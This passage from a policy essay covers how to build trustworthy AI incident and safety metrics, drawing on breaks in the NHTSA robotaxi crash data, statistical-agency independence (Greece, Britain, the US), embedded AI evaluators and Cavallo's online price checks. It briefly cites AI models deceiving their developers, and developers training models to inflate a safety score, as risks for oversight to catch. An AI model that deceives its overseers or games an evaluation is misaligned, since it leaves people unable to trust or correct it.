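Only the last row was removed, but it covers a common type of crash. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an analysis from inside NHTSA, found that the automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the system engaged. In rear-end crashes, it was the vehicle struck 97% of the time. NHTSA defends the change in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), saying that minor "fender benders" had seldom given investigators anything to act on.

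The raw counts can't show how many crashes the rule change excluded, because the fleets were growing so fast. Wiacek counted 295 crashes of light automated vehicles in 2023, 495 in 2024 and 434 in the first half of 2025, almost all under the old rule. Although the new rule requires less reporting, NHTSA now expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year, about eleven times the 2024 figure.

Crashes per mile allow a rough comparison over time for Waymo, the largest operator. Teoh and colleagues judged that 64 of its driverless crashes through 2024 were serious enough that a reasonable person might have reported them to the police, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Such crashes made up about 18% of the total, which implies roughly 350 crashes of all kinds, or 7 per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) found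 648 Waymo crashes in about 116 million miles from June 2025 to April 2026, or 5.6 per million.

The reported rate fell by about a fifth. Some of that drop probably came from the new threshold, but Waymo's software and mix of cities also changed, and the two studies cleaned the data differently. Readers can't tell from the published rates how much each of these contributed.

The new rule also changes which crashes the data contain. Suppose a company has 100 minor crashes. Other vehicles hit its cars in 90 of them, and its cars did the hitting in the other 10. If 45 of the 90 now fall below the threshold, the company reports 55 crashes, and the share in which its cars did the hitting rises from 10% to 18%. A reader could conclude that the cars had become more aggressive when their driving had not changed.

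### Restrict both periods to the same crashes

Everything that companies must report now, they also had to report before. An analyst can therefore recover a consistent series by applying the new rule to the old reports:

1. Download the current file and the archived one, which ends on 15 June 2025.
2. Keep the latest version of each report and merge reports of the same crash. The agency's incident identifier helps, but it can be missing or wrong, and two companies' reports of one crash may carry different ones.
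3. Remove events on private land, events that were not crashes, and crashes in which a human was driving.
4. Keep only the crashes that both rules cover.
5. Divide by the miles driven in each period.

The fourth step is the hardest, because the old reports often describe damage in words such as "minor" without putting a price on it. The safest common set is the top row of the table. Even there, Teoh and colleagues note that the earlier orders covered crashes that involved a vulnerable road user in any way, whereas the new one covers only crashes in which one was struck. The analyst should therefore drop old cases such as those in which a car braked for a pedestrian and was hit from behind, unless they qualify for another reason. For driver-assistance systems, NHTSA's original order also covered crashes in which a vehicle only needed a tow, so the analyst should drop those too.

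In the release notes for its public safety data, Waymo (2025) said that after the break it stopped using the human rate as a comparison for its rate of crashes with any damage or injury, because no human data exclude the same crashes. It kept its comparisons for crashes with airbag deployments, serious injuries or any reported injury, because companies would still have to report all of these.

The last group is a partial exception. The order no longer requires a report if another car bumps a stationary robotaxi, causing $600 of damage and giving a passenger a sore neck that doesn't need hospital treatment. Waymo may still report such cases, but other companies may not, so the injury series could also have a small break. The wording of the two rules is a better guide to which crashes both cover than the names of the outcomes.

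*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses two definitions of a crash worth counting. The strict one requires a visible injury or worse, a tow or an airbag deployment. The other depends on judgement, with a written guide for grading whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The study claims a difference between automated and human driving only if it appears under both definitions. Police were involved in 13% of the crashes graded "no", 24% of those graded "maybe" and 50% of those graded "yes", so the grades reflect how serious a crash was, though imperfectly.

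The choice of which crashes to count can reverse a conclusion. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's robotaxis look far worse than people if their rate includes crashes of every kind, which is about 7 per million miles. But they look 68% better if the rate includes only crashes similar to the police-reported ones, which Teoh and colleagues calculated at 1.28. The second comparison is much fairer, though still not exact, since people fail to report about half of their crashes.

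### How the agency disclosed the break

The agency did most of what a careful publisher should. It issued the amendment 53 days before it took effect and listed the changes on its website. It also declined to change another part of the definition, which covers crashes within 30 seconds of the automated system's use, partly because a different window would make trends hard to compare.

But NHTSA gives no estimate of how many crashes the threshold removed. It also changed how its charts sort crashes. They used to sort by the system a vehicle was equipped with. They now sort by the system in use before the crash and leave out reports where that is unknown, so the same crash can move from one chart to the other or disappear from both.

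In an early summary of the data, NHTSA warned that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric". The agency collects reports to find defects, so it can reasonably drop the ones that never help with that. People who want a trend are using the data for a different purpose, and they may soon face another break in the series because the agency plans to turn the reporting order into a permanent regulation.

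### How to build a series that lasts

A new incident series needs a core definition that its publisher promises not to change. For AI in general, the core might cover events in which an AI system contributed to a death, an injury that needed hospital treatment, or damage above a fixed sum. Near misses, privacy violations and deception by a model can go into extensions with their own totals. The publisher can then widen an extension later without breaking the core series.

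Any sum of money in the core should rise with inflation. At 3% a year, a repair that costs $900 today will cost more than $1,000 in four years, so a fixed $1,000 threshold gradually lets in smaller accidents.

Each severity class needs worked cases, because people interpret labels such as "moderate" differently. In one useful example, Teoh and colleagues did not count a crash as likely to be reported to police when a person complained of pain but then left the scene. They also warn that a minor crash can disable an automated car's sensors, so that it needs a tow when an ordinary car would have been driven away. A case like this belongs in the guide, with its class and the reason for it.

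**Two coders.** Two people should classify each report without seeing each other's answers, and the publisher should print how often they agree. Suppose they read 200 reports and each accepts 40 as incidents, but only 30 are the same ones. They agree on 180 of the 200 reports, or 90%. That sounds excellent, but two people who each picked 40 reports at random would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

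$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.69$$

- $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement.
- $p_e$ is the share expected by chance.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The publisher should also print the range, which here runs from the 30 incidents that both coders accepted to the 50 that at least one accepted. If next year's total is 45, a different pair of coders could explain the increase.

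Crash research shows that careful researchers can apply similar rules and exclude very different shares of incidents. Teoh and colleagues excluded 24.5% of their incidents because they happened off public roads, were not crashes or involved a human driver. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* applied nearly the same three tests to a larger set of reports from the same source and excluded 8%. The shares excluded for being on private property were 9% and 0.4%. The second study covers a different set of reports and keeps cases when the facts are unknown, but a gap that large suggests that the two teams interpreted "public road" differently.

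The publisher should divide the incident count by a denominator such as miles, users, conversations or hours of agent work, and both figures must cover the same activity. Waymo publishes miles only for cars with nobody in the driver's seat, so the count must exclude crashes with a safety driver. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage, because it thinks this would add to companies' work and change the purpose of its crash-reporting order. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report miles by month and place.

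Location matters because crash rates differ so much between cities. The 648 Waymo crashes work out to 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix and 10.2 in Austin. If Waymo had moved a tenth of its total driving from Phoenix to Austin, its overall rate would have been about 13% higher with the same software on the same streets. The city rates are uncertain, because the study estimated each city's recent miles from its share of all miles since the service began. That method would underestimate recent driving in a city that joined late, such as Austin, so Austin's true rate is probably lower.

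Some incidents come to light long after they happen, so the latest year's count is always lower than it will be later. Suppose that in January 2026 a database lists 300 incidents for 2025. A year later, it lists 360 for 2025 and 330 for 2026. Comparing the two current totals shows a fall of 8%, but comparing the counts taken in the January after each year, 300 and 330, shows a rise of 10%. The publisher should print both comparisons. The AI Incident Database already offers weekly snapshots, so anyone can compare its counts at the same age.

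**A search for what is missing.** The audit of unrecorded crime in England and Wales began with calls to the police, not with the crime records. An AI incident auditor can likewise start from insurance claims, customer complaints or server logs, draw a random sample, and check how many of the events are in the series. If the two lists came about independently, they also give an estimate of the total:

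$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

- $N$ is the true number of incidents.
- $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers on each list.
- $m$ is the number on both.

If the database has 200 incidents, the complaints have 100, and 40 appear in both, the estimated total is 500, of which the database has 40%. The real total is probably higher, because shocking incidents are likely to appear in both lists and dull ones are likely to be missing from both.

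An audit matters most when a company could suffer for reporting an incident. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise did not fully report the crash, and in 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order over the omission. The agency checks company reports against police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, but it has declined to require independent verification, partly because that would delay the reports.

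### California's first public report

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Ziosi and colleagues think early choices, including how the state sorts incoming reports, will shape how it manages AI risks for years.

The first report can show that certain kinds of incident have happened at all. A case of a model deceiving its developer outside a test would matter whatever the total. The report can also show whether developers are using the reporting system. But it can't show a trend, because there is no earlier year, and readers can't use it to compare developers, because it doesn't name them. A total of zero could mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, or that developers decided their cases did not qualify.

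Readers won't be able to conclude much from the second report either if the incident counts are small. Suppose the office reviews four incidents in the first year and eight in the second. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time.

Counting rules also matter more when totals are small, because a single decision can change the result by a quarter. The office should settle several of these rules before it publishes anything.

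| Decision | What could go wrong later |
|---|---|
| Which date places an incident in a year | The law refers to incidents reviewed since the last report, so clearing a backlog would look like a surge |
| What counts as one incident | Attackers use one stolen model three times, and the count is one in one year and three in the next |
| How to count reports from the public | The office counts a developer's report and a citizen's report of the same event twice |
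| Whether to print the four kinds separately | A fall in deaths hides a rise in deception |
| How to show what it withholds | The law lets the office leave out trade secrets and security details, and a cautious year would look like a safe one |

The state should publish the date of each incident alongside the date of its review, the number of reports it received, accepted and rejected, and the number of developers covered. The amount of use would be a better denominator than the number of developers, but the state would have to get that figure from the developers.

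The set of companies that report may also change. The law requires California's Department of Technology to consider each year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer need updating. If the legislature raised the computing threshold, fewer companies would have to report. The law also allows the office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, in which case some reports might go to the federal government instead. The office can prepare for both changes by keeping case files in a form that staff can reclassify under a new rule. Staff could then recompute the 2027 report for only the developers still reporting to the office.

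## Decide who controls the definition

California's Office of Emergency Services will choose how to count the AI incidents it reviews, but the legislature decides which companies must report, and the companies hold the evidence. Control of most metrics is similarly divided, so calling a publisher "independent" doesn't tell readers enough. An office that is free to choose its methods can still lose its budget, data or director.

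### Six powers

The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025), a handbook for American statistical offices, lists some of the ways outsiders interfere. They dictate methods, hurry or delay a release around an election, alter findings, or create jobs for political appointees with authority over what the agency publishes. The handbook also warns about appointments and budgets. Adding access to data gives six powers: control over methods, release timing, findings, appointments, budgets and data access.

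| Power | What its holder can do to a metric | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing methods | Order a different way of counting | Greece's finance ministry had €2.5 billion of hospital bills added to the 2008 deficit |
| Timing releases | Hold a figure back | Greece's chief statistician had to keep a deficit figure until after a meeting with the minister |
| Hiring and dismissing the head | Remove whoever resists | Argentina's government replaced Graciela Bevacqua |
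| Obtaining data | Supply false or partial records | Greece's accounting office sent €45 million in place of €495 million |
| Funding | Shrink or stop the measurement | A government shutdown left the United States with no unemployment rate for October 2025 |
| Publishing without clearance | Cut or block a report | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of AI research |

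Budget cuts can change a statistical series even if nobody orders a change in methods. Kroese (2025) reports in *Instilling Trust through Statistics* that the budget of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has fallen by 22% since 2010, adjusted for inflation. In 2025 the bureau stopped collecting consumer prices in three cities because it was short of staff and money. This shrank the sample used to measure inflation, even though the concept of inflation stayed the same.

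The United Nations has had ten principles of official statistics since 1994, and its General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Under them, statistical agencies should choose methods on strictly professional grounds, explain their sources and methods, give everyone equal access to the figures, and protect the confidentiality of individual records. Agencies are also entitled to comment when somebody misuses a statistic. But the principles are not binding, and they don't specify who should appoint the head of an agency or guarantee its budget, so countries have to settle that in their own laws.

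### Britain separates the producer from the regulator

Until 2008 Britain's Office for National Statistics answered to Treasury ministers. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 placed it under a new board, the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament. The Act also required the board to write a code of practice and assess whether official figures from any department comply with it. Since 2016 a separate arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, has assessed compliance. Its head reports to the board, not to the people who produce the figures.

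The regulator can't change a number. It can only criticise in public and remove a label, as the Authority did with police crime figures in 2014. This is a mild punishment, but the arrangement means that a politician who captured the regulator still couldn't alter a figure.

Ministers kept the power to set the rules on who may see figures before the public does, and at first officials could see them up to 24 hours early. In 2017, the Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers early access to its own figures.

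The Act also gives the finance minister, the Chancellor, a veto over some changes to the definition of the Retail Prices Index, an old measure of inflation that determines the payments on some government bonds. Before the Authority changes how the index works, it must consult the Bank of England. If the Bank considers the change fundamental and materially harmful to the holders of certain bonds, the Authority needs the Chancellor's consent.

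Statisticians had long considered the index flawed and usually too high, and the Authority wanted to replace its methods with those of a better one. In November 2020 the Chancellor refused to allow this before 2030, when the last of the protected bonds matures. The British veto guards against what happened in Argentina, where the government cheated its bondholders by lowering measured inflation. The veto also keeps a bad measure in use for a decade, but anyone can look up who may block the change, on what ground and until when. An AI metric that triggers a payment or a legal duty should come with a clause that sets out these terms at least as clearly.

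Independence didn't protect the quality of Britain's data. The response rate of the Labour Force Survey, the source of the unemployment rate, fell below 15% in 2023 without any interference from ministers. Kroese notes that the statistics office had to suspend some of its estimates.

### Greece's new law and Europe's fines

Greece passed its own reform, Law 3832, in March 2010. The reform took the statistics office out of the finance ministry and turned it into an independent authority, ELSTAT, with a president and a seven-member board. Members were to be bound only by the law and their conscience. The president had to work full time for ELSTAT and for nobody else.

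The law gave ELSTAT the job of compiling and publishing Greece's official statistics, but it was less clear whether "ELSTAT" meant the president or the whole board. The ambiguity would matter a great deal to the first president, Andreas Georgiou, an economist from the IMF who took office that August.

At the same time, the European Union gave Eurostat, which had lacked the power to audit, the power to examine the records of the ministries, regions and social security funds that supply the data. Radermacher (2012), the head of Eurostat, told the Greek parliament that the new powers made the agency better at finding problems in these sources. Eurostat made four visits to Greece in 2010 and three in 2011.

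In 2011 the EU added fines of up to 0.2% of GDP for countries that misrepresent their deficit or debt, deliberately or through serious negligence. Spain and Austria have both been fined. Greece was not fined for its earlier misreporting because the rule covers only what happened after it took effect in December 2011.

| | Spain, fined in 2015 | Austria, fined in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who misreported | The region of Valencia | The province of Salzburg |
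| What was missing | About €1.9 billion, mainly health spending | About €1.2 billion of debt |
| Finding | Serious negligence | Serious negligence |
| Fine | €18.93 million | €26.82 million |
| Fine as a share of the missing sum | About 1% | About 2% |

Spain's fine could have reached about €2 billion under the 0.2% limit. Spain had disclosed the problem itself and cooperated, and a harsher penalty might have discouraged the next government from coming forward. But a fine of 1 or 2% of the maximum would hardly deter a government that expected to gain much from a false figure. The fines probably do more by starting an official investigation whose findings anyone can read.

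Spain also objected that the investigation included Eurostat staff who had already visited the country about the missing spending. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument and upheld the fine in 2017.

### Fifteen years in Greek courts

On 10 November 2010 Georgiou sent Eurostat a revised 2009 deficit of 15.4% of GDP without first asking ELSTAT's board to approve it. He relied on the European Statistics Code of Practice, which gives the head of a statistics office "sole responsibility" for methods and for the content and timing of releases.

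Prosecutors opened an investigation into Georgiou in September 2011 and filed charges in 2013, according to Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case*. One case accused him of damaging the state by inflating the deficit. Appeal judges cleared him of that charge three times, the last in 2019, after prosecutors had the first two acquittals annulled, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021). He also faced separate cases for slander and breach of duty.

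In the breach-of-duty case, Georgiou faced three charges: keeping a post at the IMF, failing to convene the board for almost a year, and releasing the deficit figure without the board's consent. A court acquitted him of all three in December 2016. The prosecutor appealed, and on 1 August 2017 the Athens Court of Appeal convicted him of only the third charge and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. It held that the law gave the power to publish to ELSTAT as a body, and that Georgiou had made himself a "quasi-one-person executive organ".

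*Pour l'indépendance des statistiques grecques* (Vatikiotis, 2018) presents the critics' reading of the law. Vatikiotis argues that the law required the board's approval, that the board should have met at least once a month, and that Georgiou stopped convening it because he knew the other members rejected his calculations. He also sees a conflict of interest in running a borrower's statistics while still employed by its lender. The French Statistical Society published the article under a note rejecting its position.

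The complaint about the IMF post has some force, even though the courts acquitted Georgiou of that charge. Statisticians who measure a government's debts should not also work for its creditor, if only because of how it looks. The argument about the board is harder to settle. Someone has to be able to stop a bad chief statistician, and a board vote is an obvious way to do it, but a board with that power could also choose a deficit figure because it is convenient. Radermacher told the Greek parliament that he would not expect a board to decide technical questions about compiling the figures.

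Vatikiotis goes further and claims that the deficit was inflated. He points, among other things, to the recorded 2009 surplus of public bodies outside the main budget, which rose from €125 million to over €2 billion in later reports while the total deficit stayed about the same. He asks why the deficit did not fall. The question is fair, but other lines in the accounts can move in the opposite direction, so the larger surplus doesn't show that the total was wrong. Eurostat had checked the accounts and published five Greek reports in a row without a reservation. In *Eurostat position on announcement of criminal charges against head of ELSTAT* (2013), Eurostat's head, Radermacher, rejected the claim that the deficit was overestimated.

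Greece's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, upheld the conviction in June 2018. Georgiou had asked it to consult the EU's Court of Justice about the meaning of "sole responsibility" if it had any doubt, but the judgment did not mention his request. On 14 March 2023, the European Court of Human Rights found in *Case of Georgiou v. Greece* that this omission had violated his right to a fair trial.

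The ruling was narrower than some of Georgiou's supporters suggest. Xafa (2025) writes in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* that the court vindicated him, and faults the Greek judges for ignoring evidence in his favour. The Strasbourg judges indicated that Greece should reopen the case if he requested it, but they did not decide whether he was guilty or how to read the Code of Practice. They awarded no money because he had asked for none.

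Greece challenged the ruling in June 2023 and withdrew its challenge in July, Amstat News (2023) reported. In May 2023 the Greek court had also annulled a decision against him for "simple slander", an offence that can consist of making true statements. In September 2025 a deputy prosecutor concluded that the judges who convicted him had misread the Code of Practice, and proposed annulling the conviction without a new trial. The court annulled it in September 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026).

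The deficit figure stood, but Georgiou, who published it, needed 15 years to come through the court cases. No minister dismissed him, and he served his full five-year term. The threat came from prosecutors, who are easy to overlook when listing formal powers over a statistician. Other statisticians with unwelcome numbers will know how long he spent in court, and that may deter them from publishing. A law on independence should name the person who decides and protect that person from prosecution for honest professional judgements.

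### The dismissal of the US labour statistics chief

The National Academies recommend that a president appoint the head of a statistics agency for a fixed term, with the Senate's approval, and that the head be required to have professional qualifications. One of their examples is the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whom President Trump dismissed the same year they published the recommendation.

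On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that the economy had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000, from 291,000 new jobs to 33,000. Within hours Trump ordered the dismissal of the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

The revisions were unusually large, but they were scheduled updates, which the bureau makes twice to each month's estimate as more employers answer its survey. The cut of 258,000 was about 0.16% of all jobs, but it looked enormous because the headline figure is a small difference between two huge totals. Career staff compile the estimates, and the commissioner sees them only when they are finished.

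McEntarfer's four-year term would have lasted until early 2028. Federal law sets the length of the term but doesn't protect a commissioner from being removed sooner. Her deputy, William Wiatrowski, took over as acting head. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau, then withdrew the nomination at the end of September. In January 2026 he chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau.

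The bureau kept publishing bad news in the meantime. In September 2025 it estimated that the country had 911,000 fewer jobs in March than it had reported, which suggests that the staff still controlled the methods and the release. But after a dismissal like this, readers have to wonder whether someone skewed each good figure, and a new commissioner can't easily prove that nobody did.

The worst gap in the data that autumn had a different cause, a shutdown of most of the government from 1 October to 12 November after Congress failed to pass a budget. The bureau could not carry out its household survey for October, and it could not fill the gap later by asking people in December whether they had been looking for work in a particular week two months earlier.

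### Who holds these powers over AI metrics

Most AI safety metrics come from the developers themselves, who have usually also set the terms for outside evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators get in when a company invites or hires them. Some have also had limited access to models and very little time.

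Two arrangements from autumn 2026 go further. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October) that six METR staff had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

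| | Who sets the definition | Who pays | Who can redact | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-reporting | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, except where a law requires the report |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic sets the thresholds; METR chooses how to assess them | Mainly METR's donors, by its usual policy of refusing payment for evaluations | Anthropic, narrowly | Either side |
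| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI sets the thresholds; both sides agree the scope | Depends on the assessor | OpenAI, for confidential information | Either side |
| Government institutes | The institute, for its own tests | Taxpayers | The government, and the developer where their agreement allows | The government, or a developer that withholds its models |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | State law sets the subject, catastrophic risk | Probably the developer | Probably the developer, for trade secrets and security, as in California | The legislature, or Congress by overriding it |

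The embedded assessors have gained real power over publication and data, but almost none over the definition. METR could tell readers that Anthropic's estimate of research acceleration was close to the threshold, but it could not reword the threshold or declare it crossed. Even a narrow right to redact can remove a lot of evidence, as it did in that assessment.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't ask them to leave. National banks in the United States pay for their own supervision through fees the regulator sets. Industry funding is therefore less of a problem than it seems, provided the company can't choose the examiner or withhold the fee.

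Developers don't fund government institutes, but politicians can change the institutes' priorities. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work. An incoming minister may have good reasons for new priorities, but this change would have ended a series of measurements on discrimination by AI systems. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main contact in government. Both institutes also depend largely on voluntary agreements to test models before release.

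Illinois's arrangement is the only one in the table that gives auditors a duty the developer can't cancel. From 2028, large frontier developers must undergo a yearly independent audit. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but Kalkar and colleagues found nothing in the law that gives anyone authority to decide which auditors qualify. If developers choose and pay their auditors, "financially independent" can only mean that the auditor has no other stake in the company, and an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer.

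### Licensed verifiers and a place for statisticians

Several legislatures want to create a profession of licensed checkers, called independent verification organizations. Under a law California passed in September 2026, a state agency will designate these organizations by 2028, but developers don't have to use them. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to have organizations licensed by the Commerce Department assess them every six months.

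The most useful part of Kalkar and colleagues' own proposal is how it divides control of the definition. Lawmakers would decide which risks need checking. Before testing starts, the verifier would record a plan that names the question, the exact version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs. The verifier would have to explain any later change to the plan. A separate oversight body would judge whether the verifier's requests for information were proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access.

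If a developer still withheld evidence, the verifier could publish a finding of insufficient evidence instead of a pass. The developer could dispute a finding, but unresolved disputes would stay on the record. Payment would go through a common fund, whose administrator would also choose the experts to review contested results. Each finding would apply only to the version and use that the verifier had tested.

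Lawmakers would still be open to influence over how they define the concept. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress, under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. They object that a system built around such events would miss the harms that companies and the public face every day. A developer is entitled to propose a threshold, and it may know more about the risks than anyone in Congress. But before adopting the wording, legislators should ask which incidents from the past two years would have counted under it.

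Statisticians have asked for a larger part in this work. Flynn (2026) reports that the Royal Statistical Society's task force on AI wants regulators to build their own statistical skills and evaluate how AI systems perform in use. The task force also wants the government to give regulators powers to demand evidence about high-risk systems. Its recommendations are more about sectors such as healthcare and finance than about frontier developers, but the power to demand evidence is what embedded assessors lack most.

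The British split between producer and regulator would transfer to AI quite easily. METR or a government institute could keep producing a series, and a statistical regulator could judge whether the producer follows its own definition and announces its revisions. The regulator would need to understand sampling, linking and error, but not how to build a test for biological weapons. Britain's statistics regulator already invites organisations outside government to adopt its code. An AI evaluator could adopt it now, although a voluntary pledge is much weaker than an assessment.

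### Few experts, borrowed access and one big target

Qualified AI evaluators are scarce, and many of them share employers, friends and ideas with the developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues warn of a "monoculture" in which everyone overlooks the same risks. Licensing could make this worse at first, because any licence strict enough to be meaningful would shrink the pool. By any plausible count, fewer than ten groups can currently do the most demanding tests, so barring evaluators with past ties to developers would exclude many of the best. Publishing conflicts of interest and limiting how long one team may assess the same company seem more realistic.

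Legal powers don't guarantee access either. Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data on an algorithm that an outside company had built. The auditor had every formal right to the records, but the agency depended on the company for the data and failed to supply them in a credible, complete and timely form, so the auditor could not do the job properly. An audit law for AI should therefore place the duty to provide logs on whoever holds them, which may be a cloud provider or the business using the model.

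Public bodies face the same pressures that Georgiou and McEntarfer did. Moving a metric from a company to a government replaces one interested party with another, because a government that has promised an AI boom will not want a rising incident count. Dividing the powers helps. If a legislature fixes the budget for several years, a board appoints the head, and a nonprofit runs the tests, anyone who wants a false figure has to win over all three. A draft federal bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits unless they commit wilful misconduct. Similar protection might have spared Georgiou several trials.

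A single official metric could also become a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Police commanders with targets for lower crime recorded fewer crimes, and a developer whose licence depended on one safety score would train its models to raise that score. Private test questions and regular replacement slow this down. Rival metrics help too, and Argentina's government fined people for publishing competing estimates because those estimates worked. But if there are many metrics, each developer can quote the one that makes it look best. The best compromise is probably to make developers report against one official definition and leave outsiders completely free to publish competing estimates.

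### Where the comparison with a statistics office fails

A company covered by a series on frontier AI has far more bargaining power with the evaluator than a household has with a national statistics office. The office can sample from millions of households, so no single refusal can spoil the result. The AI series covers only a handful of companies, and if one withdraws, the evaluator loses a large part of the population, possibly including the most dangerous model.

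Statistical offices also promise to use a person's answers only for statistics, never to regulate or prosecute that person. The National Academies treat this promise as essential to getting honest answers. A danger threshold, by contrast, exists so that somebody will act on a named company's result, and the company knows this. AI evaluators can't make developers the same promise, except for aggregated reports such as California's incident summary, so they need the access rights of an inspector.

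The handbook also tells statisticians to stay out of policy. They report an unemployment rate and leave it to others to decide whether it is too high. But an evaluator that reports whether a model has crossed a threshold can trigger a halt in development, and many thresholds are worded in ways that leave the evaluator a good deal of judgement. Separating the measurement from the decision would help. METR could publish an estimate of acceleration with an error range, and a different body could use its own written rule to decide whether that estimate was high enough to require action.

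Statistics offices have also had decades to agree on what unemployment means, and an international body to write it down. AI evaluators still disagree about what counts as a unit of AI progress, and the answer may change before a law can take effect. A definition fixed by statute would be hard to manipulate but might be obsolete within a year. Legislators would do better to choose a body that can set and revise the definition, and to specify how much notice it must give of changes and who may object.

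## Test a published series from outside

An outsider who doubts a published figure usually can't see the records behind it. Economists still exposed Argentina's false inflation rate by collecting a second set of prices. Others have tested reported deficits using only the published digits, and reported economic growth using satellite images. Some of these methods can prove much more than others, but most can be applied to AI. Unlike economists, who can't rerun a past year's economy, AI auditors can often give the old test to the new model.

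### Supermarket prices in five countries

Argentina's government could punish people at home who published alternatives to INDEC's inflation figures, but it could not stop someone abroad from collecting prices from supermarket websites. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) used a program that collected prices this way every day from October 2007 to March 2011, covering supermarkets in five Latin American countries and about 20,000 products per shop.

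Cavallo averaged the price changes within each category, such as eggs, and combined the categories using the official weights. He then compared the result with the official figures for the same kinds of goods: food, drink and household products.

| Average annual inflation | Online | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

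The averages were also close in Brazil and Colombia. These comparisons make the Argentine result convincing, because if online prices generally rose faster than shop prices, a gap would probably have appeared in the other countries too.

Cavallo also tested three innocent explanations for the gap, and it remained large in every case. The supermarket might have been unusual, so he tried a second one, which sold only online and to richer customers. INDEC might have used goods under price controls, so he built an index from the 597 products marked as controlled on the shop's website. His method might have been unsuitable, so he copied the official basket of basic foods. The basket's price rose 91% online and 31% in the official figures.

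The study's main Argentine data came from one chain in one city and covered about half of the consumer price index by weight, so they could not give a rate for all consumer prices. They also could not show how INDEC had produced its figures. Cavallo found that an index rising a third as fast as online prices closely matched the official one, and he suggested that somebody had simply changed the totals. But the individual prices that INDEC's union later published were also far too low, so the falsification may have started earlier in the process.

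A false figure also has to fit with the publisher's other figures. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) notes that in late 2012 INDEC reported consumer inflation of about 10% but used a rate of about 20% to adjust GDP for inflation. Using 10% for both would have implied economic growth of more than 15% a year, which nobody would have believed.

### How households read the false figure

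Argentines worked out for themselves that official inflation figures were too low. In December 2012, Cavallo and colleagues surveyed 3,138 people and told most of them that annual inflation was 10, 20 or 30%, according to either an official or an unofficial source. All six messages were true, because enough different indicators were in circulation. People who heard that an official source put inflation at 10% responded much like those who heard 20% from an unofficial source. They were adding about ten points to the official figure, which was roughly the gap between official and actual inflation.

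The study describes this as a weighted average:

$$\pi_1 = (1 - w_u - w_o)\,\pi_0 + w_u\,u + w_o\,(o - b)$$

- $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are a person's estimates of inflation before and after hearing the figures.
- $u$ is the unofficial rate and $o$ the official one.
- $b$ is the bias the person expects in the official rate, here −10 points.
- $w_u$ and $w_o$ are the weights the person gives to the two sources.

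With $o = 10$ and $b = -10$, the official rate enters the average as 20.

The respondents were not typical of the population, because about 61% had completed higher education, compared with 16% overall, and only 24% had voted for the president, who had won 54% of the vote. Adjusting for such differences gave similar results, but the setting was also unusual, because newspapers put rival inflation estimates on their front pages. Readers of an AI safety score seldom have a rival estimate, so even those who suspect a bias can't tell how much to correct for it.

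Distrust can also outlast a real improvement. Between December 2012 and July 2013, unofficial inflation fell by five points, but households' inflation expectations rose by one point. Honest publishers face distrust too. In an American survey, 32% of respondents did not trust official inflation figures.

### First digits and deficits

In many collections of numbers that range widely in size, more begin with 1 than with any other digit. According to Benford's law, the share that begins with the digit $d$ is

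$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

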